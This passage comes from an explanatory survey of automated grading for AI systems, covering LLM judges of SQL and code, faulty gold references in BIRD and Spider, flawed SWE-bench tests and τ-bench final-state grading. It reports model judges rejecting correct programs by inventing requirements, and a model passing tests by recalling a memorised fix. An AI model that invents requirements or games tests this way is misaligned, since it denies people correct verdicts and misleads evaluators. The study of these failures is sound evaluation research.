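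The task explains most of the difference. This judge gets only the first 500 characters of the gold query's result and of the generated query's result, and classifies how well they match. It compares tables with some tolerance for formatting, and doesn't need to judge what the person wanted because it never sees the request or the queries. The sample also included every question for each database, whereas Liu and colleagues had sought out disputed cases. The people who checked the verdicts marked where they disagreed with the judge, so its answers may have influenced theirs. The model probably matters less, because GPT-4o is larger than gpt-4o-mini but no newer than the judges that scored lower on Liu and colleagues' disputed sample.

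GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o on a harder task. In *Synthetic Contrastive Reasoning for Multi-Table Q&A* (2026), it judged whether BIRD's questions matched their gold queries and agreed with people on 70% of 30 examples, erring towards rejection. It had accepted half of those examples and rejected the other half, so the 30% disagreement is not its error rate on BIRD as a whole. In *Benchmarking Text-to-Python against Text-to-SQL*, Hu, Hou and colleagues (2026) also used a judge to compare results with reference results. Three experts reviewed 600 of its verdicts and found them consistent with their own.

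A judge that compares an agent's results with those of a reference query inherits every error in the reference. Bogdanov and colleagues give an example from a BIRD database of petrol stations. The benchmark defines total price as amount times price, but the reference query for the average total price averages the price column alone, so an agent that follows the definition fails. Correcting such references raised their agent's score on that database from 65.6% to 71.9%.

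### Judging the reference

Liu and colleagues also applied their four judges to the gold queries for BIRD's 106 financial questions, the same questions on which GPT-4o had matched people 98% of the time. At least one judge rejected 65 of the gold queries. Two of the researchers classified all 65 and found 27 real errors, 16 ambiguous questions and 22 false alarms. An independent annotator confirmed 23 of the 27 errors. Between 22% and 25% of the gold queries therefore seem to be wrong, and the share could be higher because nobody checked the 41 queries that all four judges accepted.

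Some of the errors are hard to dispute. One question concerns 2 September 1998, but its gold query filters for 20 August 1997. Another is about the oldest person, but its query returns the youngest. A prover could not find either error on its own, because both queries are valid SQL and are wrong only as answers to their questions.

| Judge | Known errors found, of 27 | False alarms, of 106 queries |
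|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 48% | 5.7% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 74% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 85% | 7.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70% | 7.5% |

The "known errors" are only those that at least one judge flagged, so the first column flatters all four.

The false alarms again included invented requirements, though different ones from those in the telecom table. Most often, the judge rejected a query for not first checking that a value, such as a year or a category code, existed in the database. All three newer judges raised false alarms more often here than on the telecom queries. BIRD's financial database has column names like A3, and column descriptions reduced gpt-5.4-mini's false alarms from 17.0% to 11.3%. On four databases from Spider, where the column names are English words, such descriptions increased gpt-4o-mini's false rejects from 11.0% to 15.9%. A judge tested on one database may therefore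 need testing again on another.

### Panels of judges

Liu and colleagues combined the verdicts of a weak judge, gpt-4o-mini, and a stronger, newer one, gpt-5.4-mini, on the telecom queries. Every combination rule had a lower kappa than gpt-5.4-mini alone. Combining judges could help if they make different mistakes, but gpt-5.4-mini was right in 142 of the 154 cases where these two disagreed.

The three newer judges were more evenly matched. Their majority verdict had a kappa of 0.73 on the disputed sample, against 0.72 for Qwen alone. When Liu and colleagues accepted only unanimous verdicts and sent split votes to a person, kappa on the unanimous cases rose to 0.79. The judges settled 89.7% of the queries and left about 24 of the 234 for the person. The improvement comes from leaving out the hardest cases, so 0.79 is not comparable with a score on all the queries. Requiring gpt-4o-mini to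 agree as well cut the share settled automatically to 29%.

The published scores imply that all three judges were wrong in about ten of the 210 cases where they agreed, mostly because they passed incorrect queries. A person who reviews only the split votes would miss these errors.

In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 16 small models as judges of answers to maths, science and general questions, giving them the correct answers for reference. Voting among the best judges added 0.06 percentage points to an accuracy of about 89.5%, and debate among judges lowered accuracy in every setting tested.

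*When Is a Multi-Agent Code Judge Actually Grounded?* (Aly, Assaf and Kobti, 2026) tests whether a panel of small Qwen models can tell a correct solution to a programming problem from one with a subtle bug. For each solution, one agent forms an opinion, a second turns it into specific claims, and a third checks the claims without seeing the first agent's reasoning. The solution with more claims that pass the check wins. The panel declared a tie in 78% to 95% of comparisons and picked the correct solution in 20.7%, while the same models asked directly were right in 73.4%.

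The system's logs show why. In 76.6% of comparisons, the second agent produced the same questions for both solutions, so the answers could not distinguish between the two. The checker also agreed with 80.7% of all claims. Aly and colleagues then had the panel abstain whenever the questions were identical. Its accuracy on the remaining half of the comparisons was 36.9%, still about half that of a single judge. The check is easy to run and needs no labels, but it mostly shows that the panel had no grounds for its verdicts.

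### Code judges that reject too much

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) tested five models on more than 700 programming tasks from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs (a set of classic algorithms with known defects). Each task came with one correct program and one buggy one. The model read the task description and one of the programs, then judged whether the program met the requirement. The first prompt asked only for a verdict, the second also asked for an explanation, and the third asked for both, plus a corrected program if the verdict was no.

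On MBPP, the false-reject and false-accept rates were, in percent:

| Judge | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9 / 3.7 | 74.1 / 0.0 | 87.9 / near 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.7 / 10.3 | 35.1 / 11.1 | 39.6 / 7.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.5 / 6.6 | 55.7 / 6.9 | 62.3 / 5.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7 / 3.6 | 91.9 / 0.4 | 88.2 / 1.9 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 60.9 / 5.3 | 47.8 / 7.1 | 74.3 / 4.3 |

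All five models rejected far too many correct programs, and GPT-4o became stricter when it had to justify its verdicts. It wrongly rejected 451 correct programs, up from 184, and wrongly accepted 19 fewer incorrect ones. The prompt's request for a fix may have led it to assume that the program contained an error.

Jin and Chen sorted the explanations for 4,190 false rejects by their main complaint. In 48.2%, the judge claimed a flaw in the program's logic, often without giving an input on which the program would fail. In 14.1%, it added a requirement that the description did not contain. In 13.2%, it wrongly reported a boundary error, such as "less than" where it wanted "at most", and in 11.7% it misread the description. The remaining complaints included assumptions about input types, objections to speed or style, and imagined runtime errors, such as a crash on an input that the program handles.

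Some of these "invented" requirements may be reasonable readings of a vague request. MBPP's descriptions are often a single sentence, and Jin and Chen acknowledge that the stored solution may be only one of several valid ones. This vagueness could help explain why most of the judges rejected a much larger share of correct programs on MBPP than on HumanEval. On HumanEval, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both rejected 26.2% of correct programs with the verdict-only prompt. But vagueness can't explain why the same judge rejected more than twice as many of the same MBPP programs when it had to propose a fix.

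The models' explanations sometimes contradicted their verdicts. In 93% of its 61 contradictions, GPT-4o rejected a program but gave an explanation that favoured it. In 88% of its 147 contradictions, Gemini accepted a program while describing a defect. Even when GPT-4o correctly rejected buggy HumanEval programs, its explanation described the right symptom 98.2% of the time but the right kind of bug only 59.1% of the time.

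### Code judges that accept too much

Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, found the opposite tendency. They took 500 tasks from a competition for program-verification tools. Each task pairs a C program with an exact property, for example that the program always stops, never misuses memory, or never computes a number too large for its type. Half the programs violate their property. In one run, 14 models acting as judges missed 1,069 violations in total (a false-accept rate of about 31%) and raised 148 false alarms (a false-reject rate of about 4%).

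One of the programs amounts to this:

```
unsigned int x = any value;
while (x != 0) { x = x - 2; }
```

The loop stops if x starts at 4, but if x starts at 3, it becomes 1 and then wraps round to 4,294,967,295, the largest number the type can hold. That number is odd too, so x never reaches 0. Mistral Large 3's answer included the wrapping, but its verdict was still that the loop must end.

Bayer and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to classify the missed violations. In 44%, the judge did not examine the input or sequence of steps that causes the problem. In 27%, it found the problem but dismissed it as harmless. In another 19%, it made errors in arithmetic or logic, and in 8% it confused "this program can stop" with "this program always stops". Opus was one of the 14 models under test, so some of the mistakes it classified were its own.

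The best judges were much better than the average. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted 8.0% of violations and rejected 1.7% of sound programs. GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had rates of 9.2% and 8.1%, while Mistral Large 3 accepted 49.8% of violations. But even Opus missed 22.3% of the violations in programs of 101 to 200 lines. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that judges of agents also struggle with length when they check from long logs whether an agent followed its instructions. The percentages above come from runs without the models' extended reasoning mode, so they may understate what the models can do.

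Older studies found that model judges were lenient with ordinary code too. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues had eight models judge Java and Python functions written by people or models, and used tests to label each function correct or wrong (*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, 2025). GPT-4-turbo, the best judge, accepted half of the wrong functions. *DevBench* (2026) compared scores from Gemini 2.5 Flash with human scores and found 50 large disagreements. Gemini was too generous in 31 of them, often because buggy code looked plausible.

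### Why the errors point in opposite directions

The choice of model cannot fully explain the difference between the two larger studies, because both tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. It rejected 58.5% of Jin and Chen's correct MBPP programs and accepted 6.6% of the buggy ones. On Bayer and colleagues' C programs, it rejected only 5.1% of the sound ones and accepted 15.8% of those with violations.

The two tasks differ in how precisely they state the requirements. A judge given only a short description can imagine further requirements, whereas the C tasks define one property and leave little to add. The prompt for the C tasks also instructs the judge to ignore any other problems in the code, which rules out most of the complaints Jin and Chen list. Jin and Chen's third prompt, by contrast, encourages the judge to look for faults.

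The bugs also differ. Many of those in Jin and Chen's programs are deliberate changes to short functions, which a reader can often spot. Violations in the C programs may occur only on one unusual input, and a judge that misses that input will pass the program. Crupi and colleagues' functions fit this account, because their errors come mostly from a language model's attempts at correct code, and such errors tend to look plausible. None of these studies varied the description, the prompt and the type of bug separately, so how much each contributes is unknown.

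For anyone choosing a judge, its reputation as strict or lenient is therefore of little use without the prompt and the kind of task.

### EquiBench and program equivalence

A judge can also compare two programs, as Zeng and colleagues' judge compares two queries. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,400 pairs of programs, half of them equivalent, in Python, C, assembly language and CUDA, a language for graphics processors. Some equivalent pairs differ only in variable names. In others, the programs reach the same result in very different ways. For example, one assembly program counts the 1s in a binary number with a loop, while its partner, which a formal tool had proved equivalent, uses a single instruction.

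OpenAI's o3-mini, the best of 17 models, correctly judged whether two programs were equivalent for 78.0% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The best accuracy was 91.2% on pairs with renamed variables, but 62.3% and 68.8% in the two hardest categories. Models tended to call two programs different when their structure had changed a lot, so a grader built on them would reject correct answers that are structured in an unusual way.

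The CUDA pairs suggest how strong this tendency can be. The pairs that differ come from separate programs and should be easy to tell apart, yet o3-mini's accuracy across all the CUDA pairs was 59.0%. If it recognised every pair that differs, it must have rejected 82% of the equivalent ones. Worked examples and step-by-step instructions in the prompt hardly helped any of the models.

These results are from February 2025, and models have improved so much since then that the scores are a poor guide to how current models perform. Also, for one group of Python pairs, the label "equivalent" means that a programming-contest website accepted both programs, which shows only that they passed the same tests.

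### What theory rules out, and what it leaves open

The undecidability theorem covers judges as well as solvers, since both are programs. A language model's random choices while writing do not exempt it. If a judge gave the right verdict more than half the time on every pair, another program could go through every possible answer, since answers have limited length, add up the probabilities for each verdict and report the more likely one. That program would decide equivalence, which the theorem rules out.

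The theorem has little to do with the errors in these experiments, however. A language model can read only a limited amount of text, so it can judge only finitely many pairs, and the theorem sets no limit on how many of those pairs it gets right. gpt-4o-mini failed on the telecom queries because it treated D as the last income grade.

These errors also differ from a solver's. A solver that misses an equivalence usually gives no verdict, and one that finds a difference supplies a counterexample database. A judge supplies an explanation, which may be wrong or contradict the verdict. *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) notes that the verdict can also vary between calls. Repeating the call catches only some of these errors, since a judge may wrongly reject a query every time because it includes grade E.

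A judge can, however, propose something for a computer to check, as the language model did when it suggested proofs and counterexamples for SeQLean. Jin and Chen tried a version of this for code. When a judge rejected a program and proposed a fix, they tested both the original and the fixed program. If both passed and behaved alike, or if only the original passed, they overturned the rejection. Claude Sonnet 4.5's false rejects on HumanEval fell from 46.0% to 8.7%, while its false accepts rose from 1.9% to 3.1%. GPT-4o's false rejects on MBPP fell from 88.7% to 40.0%.

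Some of that gain is circular, because the tests included the benchmark's own, which a program had to pass to count as correct. Someone with tests that good would have less need for a judge. Without them, the filter would depend on the additional tests, which GPT-4o wrote from the same description the judge had read.

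## Expert audits: reference answers and tests that are themselves wrong

A more exact comparison doesn't help when the reference is wrong, as several gold queries above were. One request in Spider 2.0 is for the weather in July 2019 within five kilometres of latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, a point in the Persian Gulf. The gold query contains `ST_POINT(26.75, 51.5)`, but this function takes the longitude first in Snowflake, the database system that runs the query, so the query looks up the weather in north-western Ukraine.

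Because the reference query looks up the wrong place, even a grader that decides equivalence perfectly would reject every right answer to this request and accept only queries that make the same mistake.

A reviewer can find the mistake only by knowing what the numbers in the request mean and how Snowflake interprets them. LLM judges find some faulty gold queries, but they also flag enough correct ones that an expert still has to decide which are wrong.

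### Faulty questions in BIRD and Spider 2.0

*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) audited the 498 distinct questions in BIRD's Mini-Dev set and the 121 of Spider 2.0-Snow's 547 questions that have public gold queries. An AI reviewer built on OpenAI's o3 model first examined every question. It could run its own queries on the database for up to 30 rounds before writing a report. Two researchers then independently checked each flagged case, and all four team members discussed any disagreements. The team also looked for similar mistakes in other questions about the same databases. For Mini-Dev, they added errors that SQL experts at Arcwise had found in 2024.

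By this count, 263 of the Mini-Dev questions (52.8%) and 76 of the Spider questions (62.8%) are faulty. The team sorted the faults into four types, and a question can have more than one:

| Type of error | Example | Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query does not match the question's logic | Latitude and longitude swapped | 77 | 37 |
| Query misreads the data or the schema | An event's budget spans several rows, and the query does not add them up | 152 | 44 |
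| Wrong knowledge of the subject | Enrolment in grades 1 to 12 includes kindergarten | 28 | 9 |
| Ambiguous question | "Doctor's diagnosis" could be a column in either of two tables | 78 | 18 |

The kindergarten example comes with a note from the annotators that "Grades 1 through 12 means K-12", where K stands for kindergarten. An agent matches the gold query only if it follows the note instead of the question. Jin and Zhu reasonably count this as an error in the reference, but an agent that trusts the note has done what it was told.

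The headline rates count ambiguity as an error, so they don't measure how often the gold query is wrong. 185 Mini-Dev questions (37%) and 58 Spider questions (48%) have no ambiguity but some other fault. Some ambiguities also seriously affect grading. In seven Spider questions, an answer passes only if the agent strips quotation marks from the output, which the question doesn't mention.

Using an AI reviewer in the audit could have made the measured error rates too low or too high. The reviewer flagged 274 Mini-Dev questions, of which the researchers confirmed 228, and it missed 23 of the 161 errors that Arcwise had reported. The search for similar mistakes seems to have added only 12 more. Nobody systematically reviewed the questions that the AI reviewer had passed, so some errors probably remain. The rates could also be too high, because someone who starts from a written case against a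 query may be quicker to call it wrong than someone who starts from the question alone.

The Spider figure also applies to an old version of the benchmark. Jin and Zhu used the gold queries as they stood in August 2025, and the maintainers updated them that October.

### Sixteen systems on corrected questions

A faulty reference affects a grade only if it changes the result of the comparison. To measure this, Jin and Zhu drew 100 random questions from BIRD's development set and found that 48 needed correcting. They changed the gold query in 41 cases, the wording of the question in 19 and the background note in 17. In six cases they also added rows to the database to stop wrong queries from passing by luck. For example, the gold query for a question about the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix sorted lap times as text, which puts 11 minutes below 2 minutes. They rewrote the query and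 added a lap of just over 11 minutes, so that a query that sorts times as text now fails.

They then ran all 16 systems from BIRD's ranking that they could reproduce on both the original and the corrected questions. On average, 16.4 of a system's answers went from fail to pass and 8.0 from pass to fail. Twelve systems scored higher after the corrections.

Correction changed the ranking a great deal. CHESS rose from seventh place to a tie for first, as its accuracy went from 62% to 81%. MAC-SQL climbed from 14th to 5th, while GSR fell from 4th to 13th and OpenSearch-SQL from 2nd to 11th. Systems moved five places on average. Spearman's correlation between the rankings before and after correction was 0.32, where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones. Some of that movement is chance, since each of the 100 questions is worth a percentage point and many systems score close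 together.

For CHESS, 12 of the 26 answers that went from fail to pass did so after a correction to the gold query alone. In 11 of those 12, CHESS's original query matched the corrected gold query, so the earlier grade was a false reject. Five of the 12 gold queries had lacked DISTINCT inside a COUNT, the same word that separates the two Behcet queries. SFT CodeS-15B, whose accuracy fell from 56% to 52%, had also left out DISTINCT on two of those five questions, and those two answers had passed because they made the same mistake as the annotator.

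CHESS's other 14 gains came from questions where the team had rewritten the question or its note as well as the gold query. CHESS may have done better on these only because the request was clearer. The corrections may also favour certain readings, because the team revised each question for up to three rounds to reach agreement with the AI reviewer. A system built on a similar model could tend toward the same readings as that reviewer.

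### Tests that demand what the task does not mention

SWE-bench's tests can require things that the agent cannot know. In the audit that led it to abandon SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI examined the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. The reviewers judged 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) to be materially flawed.

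OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model, o3, often failed, where unfair tests are most likely, so that rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the full 500, which is a minimum because the audit didn't cover the other 362. Those 362 probably have few tests that reject every reasonable solution, since o3 kept passing them. They could still have tests that accept wrong solutions, which an audit of failed tasks would miss.

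In 49 of the flawed tasks, the tests require details of the original programmer's solution. One task is to make a diagram tool in the Pylint project read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The tests import a function, `get_annotation`, whose name appears only in the original fix. A patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails before any test checks its behaviour. In another 26 tasks, the tests check for behaviour that the task description doesn't mention. One SymPy fix resolved three issues, but the agent is shown only one of them and has to pass the tests for all three.

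An agent can pass such tests if it has memorized the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. Three experts had reviewed each of these tasks in 2024, when OpenAI built the benchmark.

OpenAI first recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, then audited it too. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, and this review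 found 200 broken tasks. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and found 249. Unlike the earlier 59.4%, these results are shares of the full public set, 27.4% and 34.1%. OpenAI put the share at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

Some tests contradict their own instructions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes an Open Library task that specifies one space, while its hidden test requires two. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post about an audit of 100 random tasks, describes a worse case. The program flipt had an "is not one of" operator that behaved exactly like "is one of". The project later fixed the bug, but the benchmark uses tests from before the fix. They require "false" as the answer to whether 3 is absent from the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so an agent that implements the operator correctly fails.

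The most common problem in that random sample was the opposite, tests that check too little. In one task, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but the tests always supply an email address. OpenAI's engineers judged weak tests to be the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the AI agents did so in 4.1%. Both groups reviewed only tasks that the filter had flagged, partly because attempts at them had failed. Weak tests cause few failures, so the filter may have missed many of them.

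A program can find some flaws without an expert. *What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) describes one that lists the names, file paths and exact messages each test depends on, and checks whether an agent could have known them. In SWE-Milestone, a benchmark of larger steps in software projects, 25 of the 98 steps had a test that depended on an unstated name or path the agent could not infer. The affected parts of the code failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without such a dependency. Removing the affected tests hardly changed the ranking of agents.

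Ding also examined four other benchmarks. Such gaps appeared in a third or more of the tasks whose descriptions came from release notes or a language model's summaries, but in almost none of the tasks that people had screened or written to fit the tests. The program can find a missing name, but it can't detect that flipt's operator is reversed.

### Patches that pass the tests but not the review

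Even a patch that passes fair tests may be unacceptable to a project's maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes it accepts. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks. About 265 had passed the tests, and the other 31 had failed and served as a separate check. Two of the maintainers work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. Together they reviewed patches for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

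The maintainers didn't know who had written which patch. Mixed in with the AI patches were 47 human ones that the projects had really merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those. METR therefore divided the acceptance rates for AI patches by 0.68, so that 100% means "as good as the human patches". The automatic score was then 24.2 points higher than the maintainers' rate, on average over five models. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These two gaps imply that about 57.6% of the models' attempts passed the tests and that the maintainers accepted about 22.7%:

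$$57.6-22.7=34.9\qquad\qquad 57.6-\frac{22.7}{0.68}\approx 24.2$$

The adjustment assumes that maintainers turn down acceptable AI patches as often as they turn down acceptable human ones. It also depends on just 47 patches, so the true acceptance rate for human patches could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%. METR's margins of error do not include this uncertainty.

The 24 points include working patches as well as broken ones. Maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not solve the problem or had bugs, and others broke code elsewhere in the project. These are functional failures, so the tests were wrong to pass them (false accepts). A third group worked but had poor code quality, such as code that was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Whether the tests were wrong to pass this group depends on whose intent counts, since these patches satisfy a user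 who wants a crash to go away but not a maintainer who will have to read the code for years.

The problems maintainers found in passing patches differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches functionally wrong. More of the problems with Claude 4 Opus's patches concerned only code quality, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet mostly improved on code quality. GPT-5 was clearly weaker on code quality than the Claude models.

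The maintainers' strictness about final details explains only part of the gap. They also rated how close each patch was to being mergeable. If a rating above 80% counts as a pass, about 85% of the human patches pass, but the unadjusted gap for AI patches is still 23.8 points.

METR does not conclude that the models are incapable of writing mergeable patches. Each agent had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, whereas human programmers usually revise their patches after review. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and later ones may do better. However, the maintainers had instructions to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents.

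Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's finding of 82 flawed tasks, because the two audits measured different things. OpenAI's engineers looked for tests that could reject a correct patch, and such a test affects an evaluation only when an agent writes a correct patch that the test rejects. METR's sample was also small and not random.

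### FrontierCode 2.0 and the maintainer's standard

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has tried to build the maintainer's judgement into the grader. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes the first version of its benchmark. More than 20 maintainers of well-known open-source projects wrote the tasks and grading criteria for their own projects, and spent over 40 hours on each task.

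Some criteria are *blockers*, which a maintainer would insist on before accepting the change. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is a weighted share of all the criteria it meets, including lesser ones such as readability. The grader checks the criteria in several ways:

| What the grader checks | How |
|---|---|
| The patch solves the problem | Runs hidden tests |
| Same, when solutions can vary widely | A language model first adapts the tests to the agent's names and wording |
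| The agent's own tests are meaningful | Runs them on the original code, where they must fail |
| The patch changes only what it needs to | Limits the files and the number of lines it may change |
| The code is well written | A language model reviews it against a written criterion |

The second method addresses the `get_annotation` problem, because a differently named function no longer fails. To find other faults, each task's author has to write a wrong solution that passes and a right solution that fails, then tighten or loosen the criteria.

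One task shows that this standard covers more than behaviour. The agent has to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly to the same place. The output is identical, but the patch fails a blocker and scores zero because the warnings would split up if someone later changed where the function prints. A maintainer has good reason to object, but a patch that crashes also scores zero, so the score alone doesn't separate functional failures from design problems.

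Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) keeps this method but has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It puts more weight on "thoroughness", meaning requirements that the agent should infer from the request and the code. If the request describes a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a sibling piece of code, a thorough agent fixes both. SWE-bench's critics object to something similar, tests that check for things the request doesn't mention. But these requirements are meant to be ones that a careful programmer could work out from the code, unlike an arbitrary function name. The project's maintainer has to judge which requirements qualify for each task.

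At release, Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score, 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%.

Cognition also audited the reference solutions. In 80% of the tasks, the reference now differs from the change the project merged, up from 60% in the first version. In one case, an AI auditor found a security hole in the merged code, and Cognition reported it to the project. These figures suggest that a merged patch is unlikely to be a flawless reference, even in a well-run project.

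Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer grading errors on their benchmark than on SWE-bench Pro. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the company keeps the tasks private to prevent models from training on them. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues that every published ranking should come with an audit trail that includes the audit's results, the hidden requirements that the tests assume and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. Keeping the tasks private makes such a trail harder to provide.

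### How far experts agree

All these audits treat the expert's verdict as the truth, yet a second set of experts often reaches a different one:

| Material | One verdict | Another verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 498 BIRD Mini-Dev questions | 161 faulty (Arcwise) | 263 faulty (Jin and Zhu) |
| BIRD's financial questions | 49% faulty (an earlier audit that Jin and Zhu cite) | About 25% faulty, or 41% with ambiguous questions (Liu and colleagues) |
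| 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks | All sound (three experts per task, 2024) | 82 flawed (at least six engineers per task, 2026) |
| 731 SWE-bench Pro tasks | 200 broken (AI agents and a researcher) | 249 broken (engineers) |
| 47 human patches | All merged (at the time) | 68% accepted (METR's maintainers) |

Few of these pairs are fully independent. Jin and Zhu's count includes all of Arcwise's errors, and OpenAI's engineers could consult the automatic analysis after forming a first opinion. On SWE-bench Pro, the engineers and the AI agents also sometimes disagreed about what was wrong with a task. The categories they chose overlapped in 74% of cases.

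Some of the disagreement arises because one side overlooked something. Snowflake's documentation, for example, specifies the order of longitude and latitude, so there is little to dispute once someone points out the mistake. Audits find more of these errors with more time, more reviewers and better tools. The 2026 reviewers of SWE-bench Verified could use 64 attempts by a capable model to decide where to look, which the 2024 reviewers did not have. If the number of known errors rises with each audit, the latest count is probably still too low.

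More checking would not resolve other disagreements. For example, most of the gap between 25% and 49% on the financial questions disappears once both audits count ambiguous questions as faulty. Similarly, METR's maintainers rated the human patches 90% of the way to mergeable on average, so they mostly agreed that the patches were nearly good enough and differed on whether to ask for changes. The unadjusted standards of individual maintainers may also matter. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn and 43 for pytest, where a single maintainer did all the reviewing.

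Errors in reference answers limit how well anyone can measure a grader. Suppose two experts each answer pass-or-fail questions correctly 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They would agree in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases, and a perfect grader would agree with either of them in only 90%. A grader that scored 97% against one of these experts must repeat some of that expert's mistakes.

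Experts can agree on a wrong answer. BIRD had two independent annotators for each question, yet more than half of the Mini-Dev questions turned out to have a fault. A panel's judgment is better evidence when its members also write down their reasons, because someone else can then check those reasons against the documentation or the data.

An expert can't determine what a truly ambiguous request meant. Only the person who made it can say whether "doctor's diagnosis" meant the one recorded at the examination or the one in the patient's file. In a benchmark, that person usually doesn't exist, because an annotator invented the question. The fair options are to accept the result of either reading, reword the question, or leave it out of the score.

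## Agents that act: grading by final state and by trajectory

Running a query or a patch's tests again does no harm, so a grader can do it as often as it needs to. An agent that books flights or refunds customers changes the *state* of the system it works in, meaning everything the system stores at one moment. Each action *a* leads from one state *s* to the next:

$$s_0 \xrightarrow{a_1} s_1 \xrightarrow{a_2} \cdots \xrightarrow{a_n} s_n$$

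The whole sequence is the agent's *trajectory*. A grader can compare only the final state with a reference, or it can read the trajectory as well. Final states are easier to compare, but they omit effects the system doesn't store, and several different final states may satisfy the same request. Judging each action on its own isn't enough either, because the same action may be allowed in one state and forbidden in another. *LatentRiskBench* (2026) therefore compares a grader that sees only an agent's last action with one that first reconstructs the state in which the agent took it.

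Much of the evidence comes from τ-bench (tau-bench), which the company Sierra launched in June 2024. In the benchmark, a language model plays a customer of an airline or a shop. The agent under test handles the customer's request with tools that read and write a database, and it must follow a written policy. Later versions are called τ²-bench and τ³-bench.

### Rebooking one flight

Suppose Dana has a ticket for 24 May. She asks an agent to move her to a flight on the morning of 25 May and to charge the difference to her Visa card. Two flights fit, at 8:00 and 10:00, and each costs $40 more. Whoever wrote the reference chose the one at 8:00.

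| | New flight | Visa, net | Mastercard, net | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 8:00 | $40 | $0 | – |
| First run | 8:00 | $40 | $0 | Accept |
| Second run | 10:00 | $40 | $0 | Reject |

In the first run, the agent charges Dana's Mastercard by mistake, refunds it, and then charges the Visa. The database stores only the net amount for each card, so its final state matches the reference and the grader accepts the run. That is correct if Dana cares only about the flight and the final price. But if the mistaken charge took the Mastercard over its limit and the bank added a fee, the result is a false accept, because the fee is in the bank's records, which the grader doesn't check. Storing every payment separately would reveal the mistaken charge and refund, but it would also give correct runs more ways to differ from the reference, for example in the order of two entries.

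The second run is a false reject, since Dana would have been happy with either flight. The reference could list both final states, or the grader could check conditions instead: a flight on 25 May before noon, $40 on the Visa, and no other changes.

A program can check whether two finite databases match by comparing their rows. The grader compares results from one starting state, as execution accuracy does with one test database, so the undecidability of query equivalence doesn't matter here.

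### Wrong and incomplete references in τ-bench

*SABER* (2025) audited every airline and retail task in τ-bench and found many references like the one for Dana's flight. One customer has to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the benchmark accepts only one of them. Another booking passed only without bags, although the audit judged that including three free bags was equally acceptable. Necessary detail was missing from 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail ones. Errors in the references limited scores to roughly 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail tasks.

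In at least three airline tasks, the reference was to do nothing, although according to the audit the agent should have cancelled a reservation, changed flights or booked a new ticket. Such a reference causes both kinds of error, because an agent that does the work fails and one that does nothing passes.

With corrected references and fuller instructions, airline scores rose from 45.3% to 78.9% for GPT-5, from 51.3% to 72.1% for Claude Sonnet 4, and from 49.3% to 58.5% for an open-weight Qwen3 model. GPT-5 moved from last of the three to first. Some of the gain comes from the fuller instructions, so the increases don't measure how many correct runs the old references had rejected.

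### Passing by doing nothing

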